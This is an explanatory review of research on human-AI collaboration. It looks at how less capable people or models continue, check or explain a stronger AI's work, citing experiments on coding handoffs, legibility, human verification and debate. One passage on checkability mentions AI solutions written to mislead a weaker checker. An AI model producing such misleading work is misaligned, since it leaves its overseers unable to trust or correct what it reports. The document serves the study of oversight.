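# Human-AI collaboration when a less capable partner must continue or check the AI's work

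## What does it mean for a weaker partner to follow an AI's work?

In much human-AI collaboration, the AI does work that the person could also do, but more slowly. When the AI is better at the task than its partner, the partner may have to finish or take responsibility for work beyond their own ability. For example, a programmer may receive a fix for her program that she could not have written, or a doctor may receive a diagnosis based on a pattern he never learned to see. A weaker AI system working with a stronger one is in much the same position.

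*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) points out that human chess players often copy a move that a program recommends and then cannot follow it up. The move is excellent for a player who will also find the next several moves, but anyone else ends up in a position with a good continuation they can't find.

### Less capable at what?

"Less capable" here means worse than the AI at the specific task. Such a partner may still have authority or knowledge that the AI lacks. A judge who is worse than an AI at searching case law still has the authority to rule, and a nurse may know that a patient has stopped taking his tablets even though no record shows it.

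*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (a 2022 survey) distinguishes a gap in knowledge from a gap in computational capability. A person with the same information as a machine may still reach a different decision, because people have limited computational capability, but most of the research the survey covers assumes that the two disagree because one has information the other lacks. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses an existing model based on the same two differences and argues that it is too general to distinguish relying on an AI from complementing it, which requires the team to do better than either member alone.

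The two gaps need different remedies. Sharing the missing information closes a gap in knowledge, as when the nurse mentions the tablets. This can fail because people are often unaware of which information they have and the AI model does not, according to field research cited in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022). Sharing information doesn't close a gap in ability, since it won't enable a weak chess player to see ten moves ahead. The work itself has to take a form that the weaker partner can handle.

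Many experiments on the capability gap involve no people, and instead pair a stronger AI system, the *senior*, with a weaker one, the *junior*. Hamade and colleagues used a chess program as the junior, one that imitates human players at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) paired language models, arguing that both partners can be made less capable while keeping the gap between them. This is a reasonable starting point, but it is an assumption. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) acknowledge that what a small model can follow may differ from what a person can follow, and they ran no test with people.

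### Why work changes hands

A *handoff* is the moment when control of an unfinished task passes from one worker, human or AI, to another. The *successor* is the person or model that must continue the task.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code, the company's programming agent (an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code), stops and why people interrupt it. Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped because it lacked passwords or access (12%) or needed approval (11%). In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 7%, they had received enough help to go on alone, and in a further 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the program. These shares are rough, because Claude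 itself sorted the reasons and they concern one product. Only the people in the two 7% groups fully took over the work. In most of the other cases, the person supplied something the agent lacked, and the agent carried on.

Other handoffs happen because a person is responsible for the final decision. West and colleagues mention doctors who must make the final decision on an AI-drafted treatment plan, and judges who may have to rule on cases that AI lawyers present. In these cases, the person has to check the work before signing it, and may have to change it.

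Work also passes from stronger models to weaker ones. An operator can save money by using a strong model for the hard part of a job and a cheaper one to finish it. Other handoffs are for safety. Anthropic runs small automated classifiers over requests to its model Fable 5, and when one detects a restricted biology task, the request goes to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. The weaker model then continues a conversation that the stronger one began, and according to Anthropic's support page, it stays selected for the rest of that conversation unless the user switches back.

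Some handoffs happen without warning. Hamade and colleagues compare their chess experiments to a self-driving car that must be ready to return control to its driver at any moment. When there is time, the outgoing worker can leave a *handoff note*, meaning a summary, log or structured record for the successor. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through a repair and gave the next agent either the program files alone or the files with a full log of events, a free-form summary, or a form with fixed fields. They also distinguish how easily work can be resumed from the successor's ability. A strong successor may solve the task without a note, after laboriously reconstructing what its predecessor did, while a weak one may fail even with a good note.

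### Continuing, checking and explaining

To "follow" someone's work can mean being able to continue it, to check it or to explain it. These abilities are easy to run together, and an example from West and colleagues helps to pull them apart. A person and a language model set out to prove that the first n natural numbers sum to n(n+1)/2. (For n = 4, that is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and 4 × 5 / 2 = 10.)

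The model might open with the generating function A(x) = x + 2x² + 3x³ + …, an infinite polynomial that stores a sequence in its coefficients. Or it might begin a proof by induction, which shows that the formula holds for n = 1 and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Both openings are correct. Suppose the model stops after writing one of them.

*Continuing* the induction takes school algebra. The successor assumes the formula for n, adds the next number, and rearranges: n(n+1)/2 + (n+1) = (n+1)(n+2)/2, which is the formula for n+1. Continuing the generating function takes three facts that the opening line doesn't suggest: A(x) equals x/(1−x)², dividing by 1−x replaces the coefficients with their running totals, and the coefficient of xⁿ in the result, x/(1−x)³, is n(n+1)/2. These steps are routine for someone who has taken a combinatorics course but almost impossible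 to guess for someone who hasn't.

West and colleagues define a senior's solution as intelligible to a junior if the junior can take over at random points without causing the task to fail. They base a training method, tandem training, on this definition. Hamade and colleagues had already proposed the same standard for chess moves. It suits chess because a strong move may have no short explanation, but one can always observe whether a weaker player manages to follow it up.

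Continuing the work successfully doesn't prove that the partner understood it, though. A successor baffled by the generating function could ignore it, write the numbers from 1 to n in a row with the same numbers in reverse underneath, notice that every column adds up to n+1, and finish the proof that way. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own experiments, where a pair of models may succeed because the junior used what the senior wrote, because the two divided the labour, because one corrected the other's errors, or because the junior reasoned partly on its own.

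*Checking* starts from a finished solution and often takes less skill. Someone who could never have found the formula for A(x) can still multiply (1−x)² by x + 2x² + 3x³ + … and see that everything except x cancels. *Checkability* means that a given checker accepts correct solutions and rejects incorrect ones, including those written to mislead the checker. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) calls these two requirements completeness and soundness. Both are necessary, since a checker who accepts every solution satisfies completeness but catches no errors.

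*Explaining* means being able to say why the result holds, or how the solver arrived at it. Induction explains the sum rather poorly, because a reader can verify both steps and still not know where n(n+1)/2 came from. The two rows of numbers make this clear, since they form n columns of n+1, which add up to twice the sum. Kirchner and colleagues use "explainability" for an account of the model's own reasoning, right or wrong, and treat it as separate from whether a reader can verify the answer. Either can exist without the other. They add that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. That seems right for a proof, but less so for a treatment plan that a doctor will have to adapt when the patient gets worse.

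A partner may be able to trust work without knowing how to extend it, or extend work that is wrong. A mathematician may have every reason to trust a proof that a computer has verified line by line in a formal language, yet not know which of its ten thousand lines to change to prove a slightly stronger theorem. Now suppose a draft claims that the first n numbers sum to n(n+1)/2 + 7, and first proves the step from n to n+1. The algebra is correct, because adding n+1 to both sides gives the formula for the next number, with the 7 intact. A successor could easily extend this draft, but the claim is false. The algebra in this step doesn't reveal the error, but checking n = 1 does, since the formula gives 8 instead of 1.

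Roytburg and colleagues found a similar split in data. On competition mathematics, the models whose partial solutions most helped weaker models also tended to write solutions that a weak model could check well. The rank correlation between this help and the checker's precision (the share of flagged solutions that really were wrong) was 0.90 when the researchers planted the errors. On graduate-level science questions, the corresponding correlation was 0.77, but it fell to −0.09 after they controlled for solution length. Their explanation is that a small model can redo a line of arithmetic but cannot re-derive a chemistry fact it never learned.

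### How researchers measure it

The work that a weaker partner has to follow is often a *reasoning trace*, the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Much of the current concern about these traces comes from how developers train the models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a problem, an automatic test checks the final answer, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The reward does not depend on whether anyone else could use the trace.

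*Legibility* is how easily a given reader can follow a piece of work. Roytburg and colleagues note that earlier studies define the word inconsistently. Some measured whether a weak checker could reject bad answers, others asked an AI judge whether a person could follow the text, and others asked people. Jiao and colleagues instead measure how well the junior predicts each next fragment of the senior's text. The same reasoning could score well on one of these measures and badly on another, so calling a model's reasoning "legible" means little unless the measure is named. A *legibility tax* is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to produce solutions that are easy to check as well as correct.

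One measure of how well a weaker model can continue a stronger model's work is *transfer utility*, which is how often the weaker model reaches the right answer when given the first part of the stronger model's trace. Roytburg and colleagues cut each trace at many points and average the results. If a weak model answered 20% of problems correctly after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% after all of it, the average over those four cuts would be 55%. This score can mix the ability to continue the reasoning with the ability to extract an answer from the text, since a trace cut late enough may already contain the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) separates the two by running the weaker model twice on each partial trace. In one run the model must answer at once, which tests extraction, and in the other it may reason further first.

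*Handoff robustness* is how well a solution still works when a weaker partner takes over parts of it. It equals the pair's score as a percentage of what the stronger, senior partner scores alone. If the senior solves 60 of 100 problems alone and the pair solves 54, the robustness is 54/60, or 90%.

That percentage is easy to misread without the solo score. A senior that solves only 40 problems alone and 39 with its junior has a robustness of 97.5%, but the pair gets 15 fewer problems right. The same thing happened when Jiao and colleagues compared a senior with ordinary training to one whose training strongly penalised any departure from the junior's way of writing. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct. The penalised senior had the better robustness, 98.0% against 94.3%, but it solved fewer problems both alone (50.15% against 55.56%) and with its junior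 (49.15% against 52.40%).

The comparison should also include the junior's unaided score. If the junior in the invented example could solve 54 problems without help, it could have reached a robustness of 90% while ignoring everything the senior wrote.

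## Can people continue work that an AI has begun?

Most of the evidence on human successors comes from programming. Programmers often inherit each other's code, and automatic tests can show whether the new programmer has successfully added a feature.

### Inheriting a stranger's code

For *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. Those who preferred working with AI assistants used them and produced 39 solutions, while the rest produced 37 without AI. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it, without AI, to let users also search recipes by cost. Forty started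 from AI-assisted code and 35 from unassisted code.

The researchers compared the two groups on four measures, including CodeHealth, test coverage and perceived productivity. CodeHealth is an automatic score from 1 to 10 that drops for each pattern known to make code hard to understand. Test coverage is the share of the program's lines that its tests run. Perceived productivity is the average of ten questionnaire items on a scale from 1 to 5.

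| Measure | From AI-assisted code | From unassisted code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 min | 173 min | −37 min (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Mean perceived productivity | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the interval for completion time is so wide that starting from AI-assisted code could have cut the 173 minutes by about half or increased them by a fifth. The researchers had calculated that they needed 128 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75 successors, the chance was about 57%. The times are also noisy because about half of all participants worked in more than one sitting, and many of them had to estimate afterwards how long they had spent.

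Borg and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about the likely effect and updates it with the data. When the first developer was a habitual AI user, they estimated that AI assistance cut the successor's time by 12.6%, with a 95% interval from 45% less to 33% more. The data don't settle whether it saved any time, since the probability that it did was 76% under a neutral starting assumption but below 40% under a pessimistic one.

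The same analysis did find a small lasting gain in CodeHealth, of 0.10 points, when a habitual AI user had written the first version with an assistant. By comparison, the gain was 0.16 points when the first author was an advanced Java programmer rather than a beginner. There was also a hint of a drawback, as 55% of the successors who started from AI-assisted code made an already complicated method worse, generally by adding another branch to the search, compared with 31% of the others. But those who started from AI-assisted code were also more likely to remove such a complication (20% against 9%).

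This is fairly reassuring for a software team whose members use AI assistants, but it is much weaker evidence about a person who takes over work from an AI more capable than they are. The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, when the assistants were mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and the researchers saw nobody give the whole first task to an autonomous agent. One student complained that the AI was "terrible at bug-fixing". The successors were mostly experienced professionals. An unfamiliar set of Java tools slowed many of them down, and one reckoned that the actual code changes took less than five minutes.

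The code they received was also finished: every first-phase solution had passed an acceptance test, and a human developer had judged it good enough to submit. Nobody had to continue a half-finished change or a plan that only its originator understood. The comparison also covers only the successors whose own solutions passed the tests, 75 of the 225 developers assigned to the second phase. If one kind of code made more people give up, the completion times of those who finished might not show it.

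### Extending code that an agent wrote for you

In a later experiment, the AI did much more of the writing. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of tic-tac-toe in which players place two symbols per turn on a 5×5 board. One group worked with a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

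After at most 50 minutes, the students answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. The questions covered which functions the code contained and what would happen if a given line changed. The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning (occupying all four corners), colour the symbols and build a reset button. Everyone had only the chatbot for this part, so it tested what people could do without the agent but with some help.

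The agent group built better games faster, but then scored much lower on the comprehension questions (a standardised difference above 0.8, conventionally considered large). The two groups did not differ significantly on the extension task. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to two effects that roughly cancelled out: agent users started the extension with better code but understood it less well, and both good starting code and good understanding were associated with a better extension.

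They also report that, among people whose games had started out equally good, chatbot users did better at the extension than agent users. But matching people this way tends to pair skilled chatbot users with less skilled agent users, because a student had to be fairly skilled to build a game with the chatbot that was as good as the agent's, while even a novice could get one from the agent. The researchers adjusted for skill with a 12-question quiz on web programming, but a short quiz is unlikely to capture all of it. The drop in comprehension doesn't depend on this adjustment, so it is the firmer result.

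These students had at least read the requirements and watched the game take shape from the start, which someone arriving later would not have done. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) gives some idea of how much this helps. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short Java method alone and another with a language model's help, and for a third task only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in both methods and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

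People found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had produced with the model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. Finding an error took them about 33, 42 and 87 seconds, after adjusting for experience and other factors. So people who had prompted a model and fitted its output into a program had knowledge of the code much closer to an author's than to a stranger's. They said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in code they had written alone, and 34% of those in model-assisted code.

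The figures for unseen code come closest to a successor's position, but they probably overstate the effect of not having written the code, because those participants had also never worked on the problem, and a successor sometimes has. The experiment also tested only error-finding in a single method, and someone can spot a reversed comparison without knowing how to extend the program around it. At this scale, using the model saved time overall, since it cut about ten minutes from programming and added 30 seconds to the search for errors. Some participants expected the difference in understanding to grow with the size of the program, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

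Doing well on one change to a program is weak evidence that someone is ready to make the next. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports that programmers performed better when they used GitHub Copilot to modify existing code, but did not reliably understand the code any better.

### Stepping in while the AI is still at work

Outside such experiments, people mostly step in briefly and then let the AI continue, as they do with Claude Code. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) reports on developers who worked with a coding agent on 33 real software issues. Participants wrote code by hand in only 14 of the issues, and in 10 of those they merely edited what the agent had suggested, so they added new functionality themselves in at most four. They more often tested and debugged by hand, doing so in 21 issues. Participants asked for code changes in half of their prompts, but in more than a quarter they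 asked for an explanation of the existing code, as a person might before taking over.

Continuing an agent's work is harder when the agent can do more than its user. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared coding agents with simpler assistants that complete code or answer questions. They found that agents could finish tasks that participants might not have managed themselves, but that it was still hard to get users to understand the agents' behaviour. Such a user may have a working program but be unable to continue the work when the agent stops.

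Letting the user take over is a standard feature of web agents, which operate a browser on a person's behalf. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people try two of these agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, for the first time. The tasks were planning a holiday, making slides and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. With both agents, the user could take control of the browser partway through and then return it. In Operator, users did this for steps such as logging in.

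Participants generally completed the tasks, which Shome and colleagues had chosen to be simple, but struggled with agents that communicated too much and had little awareness of their own limits. The researchers deliberately included no group that worked without an agent, so their results can't show whether taking over from an agent is harder than doing the whole task alone. Also, a user who logs in to an airline's website needs a password but doesn't have to continue the agent's reasoning.

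Mathematics would be a better test, because a half-finished proof can be very hard to continue. There, too, the person usually directs the work. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers and language models settled an open question about AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The work took about two weeks and over 100 prompts to GPT-5.4 Pro, some of which ran for two hours. The models did most of the reasoning, while the researchers decided which directions to pursue and told the model to look for a disproof after it had repeatedly failed to prove the conjecture.

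The researchers then reviewed the finished solution and found several passages that needed elaboration or clarification, which the models had missed in their own reviews. The researchers were able to build on AI-written mathematics by redirecting it and filling in the unclear parts. But they were experts, with the training to see where an argument needed more detail. The project had no comparison group, so it can't show how a less expert reader would have done with the same draft.

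Some systems build this kind of steering into their design. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a group of mathematical agents that write a readable report for a mathematician when they get stuck. The mathematician annotates the report or gives instructions, and the agents resume from where they stopped. *Deep Interaction* (2026) proposes that a person edit a model's written reasoning, after which the model generates a new continuation and answer. In both systems, the AI continues the work after the person intervenes, so the person can correct a bad step without being able to work out the next one.

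### Why taking over is hard

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, described this difficulty long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves the operators of industrial plants with two jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it fails. While they watch, they get little practice at controlling the plant by hand, so their skill fades. Yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal.

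Bainbridge also pointed out that operators need a picture of what the plant is doing and where it is heading, and that this takes time to build. Process plant operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Later researchers called this picture *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

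Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then the system failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working through the decisions to passively following them.

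Studies of automated driving suggest that people can take back control well before they can steer steadily. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers typically took back control within a few seconds. They were slower if they had been holding a device or looking at another task, and faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. But in a driving simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds before their steering became stable. Measuring only how quickly a person starts work after taking over from an AI would miss the time they need to do it well.

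Much of this applies to reasoning tasks. Oertel and colleagues link the ironies of automation to generative AI, whose users shift from producing work to evaluating it. The results of the web-game experiment fit the account of passive processing fairly well. The six students who at some point accepted the agent's edits by simply sending the next prompt averaged 62% on the comprehension questions, while the seven who at some point approved changes file by file averaged 78%. But the groups were tiny, and the students chose how to review. Those who approved changes file by file also knew slightly more about web programming beforehand, so the difference may not come from reviewing.

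Using AI may also deprive people of the practice they need to take over its work. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI assistance scored lower on a later comprehension quiz, especially if they had delegated the writing of code. According to *Faster but Not Wiser*, the biggest difference was on questions about debugging, a skill people need when an agent leaves them broken work. However, these developers failed to acquire a new skill, whereas Bainbridge's operators lost one they already had. Showing a similar loss from AI use would require an experiment that followed experienced people for months.

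Someone who takes over a half-finished proof mostly doesn't face the time pressure of a driver who must work out what is going on while the car is moving. They can reread the proof, look up a theorem or ask a colleague. Unlike the driver, they can also discard the work and start again.

However, drivers have an advantage over weaker partners because they already know how to do the task. After some seconds of looking at the road, an ordinary driver has most of what they need, and they rarely have to know why the car was in the left lane. Someone who takes over a proof may lack the mathematics to see why its author introduced a particular function, and better alerts or more time to prepare won't supply it. This limits how far the driving results apply to weaker partners.

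### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have given people a stronger AI's reasoning, cut off at a random point, and asked them to finish the problem, though relevant work may exist under another name. Teachers, for example, have long given students partly worked solutions to complete, but they write those solutions so that students can follow them. In the closest experiments with AI, a model, rather than a person, continues the work. KC and Budathoki interrupted coding agents partway through a repair, and they note that they measured whether the final repair was correct, not its broader usefulness to people.

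The experiment would not be very hard to run. It needs a strong model, a set of problems with definite answers, and people who can solve some of these problems but not most. Suppose the model solves 90 out of 100 and the participants, working alone, average 30. Each participant would then attempt some new problems alone and others with the start of the model's reasoning, cut off at a random point. Participants would have the same total time in every condition, so that the measured benefit of the model's reasoning accounts for the time spent reading it.

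The researchers would have to include reasoning that was heading for a wrong answer, because people who take over an AI's work in practice inherit that too. If people solved 54 out of 100 problems with the partial reasoning, handoff robustness would be 54/90, or 60%, and they would have solved 24 more problems than they did working alone. The researchers should also break the scores down by where the reasoning was cut off, since the average could be good even if almost nobody can continue from some points in the middle.

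A good score might not show that participants continued the model's work, since they could have copied an answer already in the text or ignored the model's approach. To measure copying, the researchers could ask a separate group to answer immediately after reading. The group has to be separate because people who have already guessed remember their guess. Participants would also show their work, and raters who didn't know which condition it came from would judge whether it used what the model had written.

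Another group should receive partial solutions by human experts, cut off in the same way and matched for length. Without this group, researchers couldn't tell whether people who did poorly had struggled with the AI's way of reasoning or with continuing anyone's unfinished argument. Borg and colleagues made a similar comparison, since their control group inherited code that people had written without AI. They were also short of participants, and a new study could face the same problem. Having each person attempt many problems under several conditions would get more out of a small sample, but the researchers would have to vary the order so that practice and tiredness didn't favour one condition.

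The simplest experiment uses a single handoff. One closer to West and colleagues' standard of intelligibility would pass the problem back and forth. The person would write a few steps, the model would continue from them, and the person would take over again. The results would be harder to interpret, because a strong model might correct the person's mistakes without pointing them out.

With little extra effort, researchers could also give the same cut-off solutions to the small models they use as juniors. If people and small models succeeded and failed on the same solutions, experiments with pairs of models would be much better evidence about people. But if a small model could finish solutions that confused most people, training a strong model to suit it might help a human partner little.

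## How well can people check AI work they could not have produced?

Researchers have more direct evidence about people checking an AI's finished work than about people continuing its unfinished work, perhaps because checking experiments are simpler. Participants judge whether an answer is right, and researchers compare their judgments with the truth. How well people can check work depends first on the kind of work.

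### When checking is easier than solving

Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify, like the formula for the generating function in the proof about sums. Programs can also be easy to check if someone has written tests for them. A person who couldn't write a route planner can still run one on 50 familiar trips and check the routes. But passing those tests doesn't show that the planner will correctly handle a ferry that runs only in summer.

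Readers have even less to check in a formal proof. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, a computer checks every step, so nobody has to read the steps to know that the conclusion follows. A person still has to confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own and that the formal statement is the theorem they care about, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass the computer's check.

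An ordinary written argument is much harder to check, because one wrong step can invalidate it and the reader doesn't know where to look. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, one of them wrong, and a reader judges each step correctly 99% of the time. The reader will very probably flag the wrong step, but will also flag about two of the 199 sound ones. An expert can work through the flagged steps to find the real error. Someone who could not have written the proof often can't, because they can't tell a gap in the argument from a step they lack the training to follow. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review.

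Even an expert can't always tell whether work is good by reading it carefully. A database design may work for a thousand customers and fail for a million, and a treatment plan may look sensible until the patient reacts badly to it. The checker has to predict what will happen when the work is used, which can take as much skill as producing it.

### How many errors get through

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 solutions, of which 900 are right. A checker catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. The checker then accepts 855 right solutions and 40 wrong ones, so 4.5% of the accepted work is wrong, compared with 10% without a check. However, 45 of the 105 solutions the checker rejects are right.

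The table shows what share of accepted solutions are wrong, depending on the AI's accuracy and the checker's catch rate. The checker rejects 5% of correct solutions in every case.

| AI's accuracy | Checker catches 30% of errors | Checker catches 60% | Checker catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24.0% | 15.3% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 7.6% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A low error rate in accepted work is weak evidence of a good checker, because it also depends on how accurate the AI is. An excellent checker of a 70% accurate AI ends up with about the same error rate as a mediocre checker of a 90% accurate one. If the AI is 99% accurate, even someone who accepts everything unread has an error rate of only 1%.

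High accuracy also means that most of the solutions a checker rejects are correct. If an AI is right 99% of the time, the checker who catches 60% of errors would reject about 55 solutions out of 1,000, and only six of those would be wrong. A checker who notices this has good reason to reject fewer solutions, and will then miss more errors.

The table treats accuracy and catch rate as independent, but they probably aren't. A better AI may make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving mainly the subtle ones. If its accuracy rose from 90% to 95% while the catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, the checker would accept 40 wrong solutions, as many as before.

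### Judging answers outside one's expertise

Early experiments were somewhat encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model before answering difficult questions did better than either the model or people working alone. The same year, William Saunders and colleagues reported that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed.

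A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that, on average, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the combination typically did better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A weaker partner is in the second situation. The overall loss was not detectable in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone, so it may not apply to newer systems.

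Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman's data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that participants succeeded partly by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

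To test people without such knowledge, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 participants four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, an early OpenAI chatbot, answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. They first answered alone, then questioned the model, spending about seven minutes on each question.

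People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always adopting the answer the model gave when asked directly. They ended up with the right answer in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. Their overall score implies that they also went against roughly 18% of the model's correct answers.

The 38% figure overstates how well people can catch the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation, so there was no error left to catch. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. This takes some skill, but it depends on the model being inconsistent, and it would be much harder with a model whose mistaken view was coherent.

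If people rejected correct answers just as often when checking a model that was right 95% of the time, they would make its answers less accurate. Out of 1,000 two-option questions, they would turn about 170 right answers into wrong ones and correct at most 50 errors. They might well defer more to a better model, but then they would probably catch fewer of its errors too.

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. One possible remedy is to make people consider the opposite answer. In one study, half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options, and they then moved less towards its preferred answer than the other participants did. They were right 73% of the time, against 69% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, they did better on the questions that the model got wrong.

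Seven minutes may be too short to check an answer, especially without outside sources. A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues removed both limits. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list from GPT-4 of points to look up to verify its answer.

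The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%. So after about 16 hours of research per person, people did no better than if they had accepted every answer unread. They also became more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This fits *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

The list may have failed because it mixed good advice with distractions. For the wrong answers, experts judged that at least one point on the list would probably lead a non-expert in a useful direction, but often fewer than half would. Deciding which point to pursue already takes some expertise. Both groups received the model's explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation helped or misled them.

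### Debate between models

In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The method is meant to help someone who could not find a flaw alone to recognise it when the other side points it out.

Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped judges more than a single adviser did. But the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see, so the judges lacked information rather than ability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 non-experts without hiding a text from them. They chose scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In each condition, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

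The judges picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other people instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is good evidence that the debates corrected some false beliefs. It is weaker evidence that debate beats a single adviser, because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The final scores differed by nine points, which could easily be chance with roughly a hundred people per condition. A score of 57.6% is not very reassuring either, since guessing gets 50%. The single adviser was also less reliable than most AIs that people actually use, which would usually be right.

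When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges, but they gave only about a quarter of the verdicts. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, though a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

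People did better at judging claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had firm opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with AI debate. The two experiments' results may differ because almost everyone had heard a good deal about COVID-19, while very few people know about mirror life.

In all of these experiments, people chose between two short answers, knowing that exactly one was right. None tested how well people check a long piece of work, such as a 40-page proof or a large program, where the reviewer doesn't know how many errors there are, if any. Kirchner and colleagues did have people check written solutions under a time limit, but this was part of training a model to write solutions that are easier to check.

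### When programmers can't keep up

Even a checker with enough skill can run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it joins the shared code.

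The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
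| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. It would be surprising if reviewers had read twice as much code with the same care, though a silent approval may follow a careful reading.

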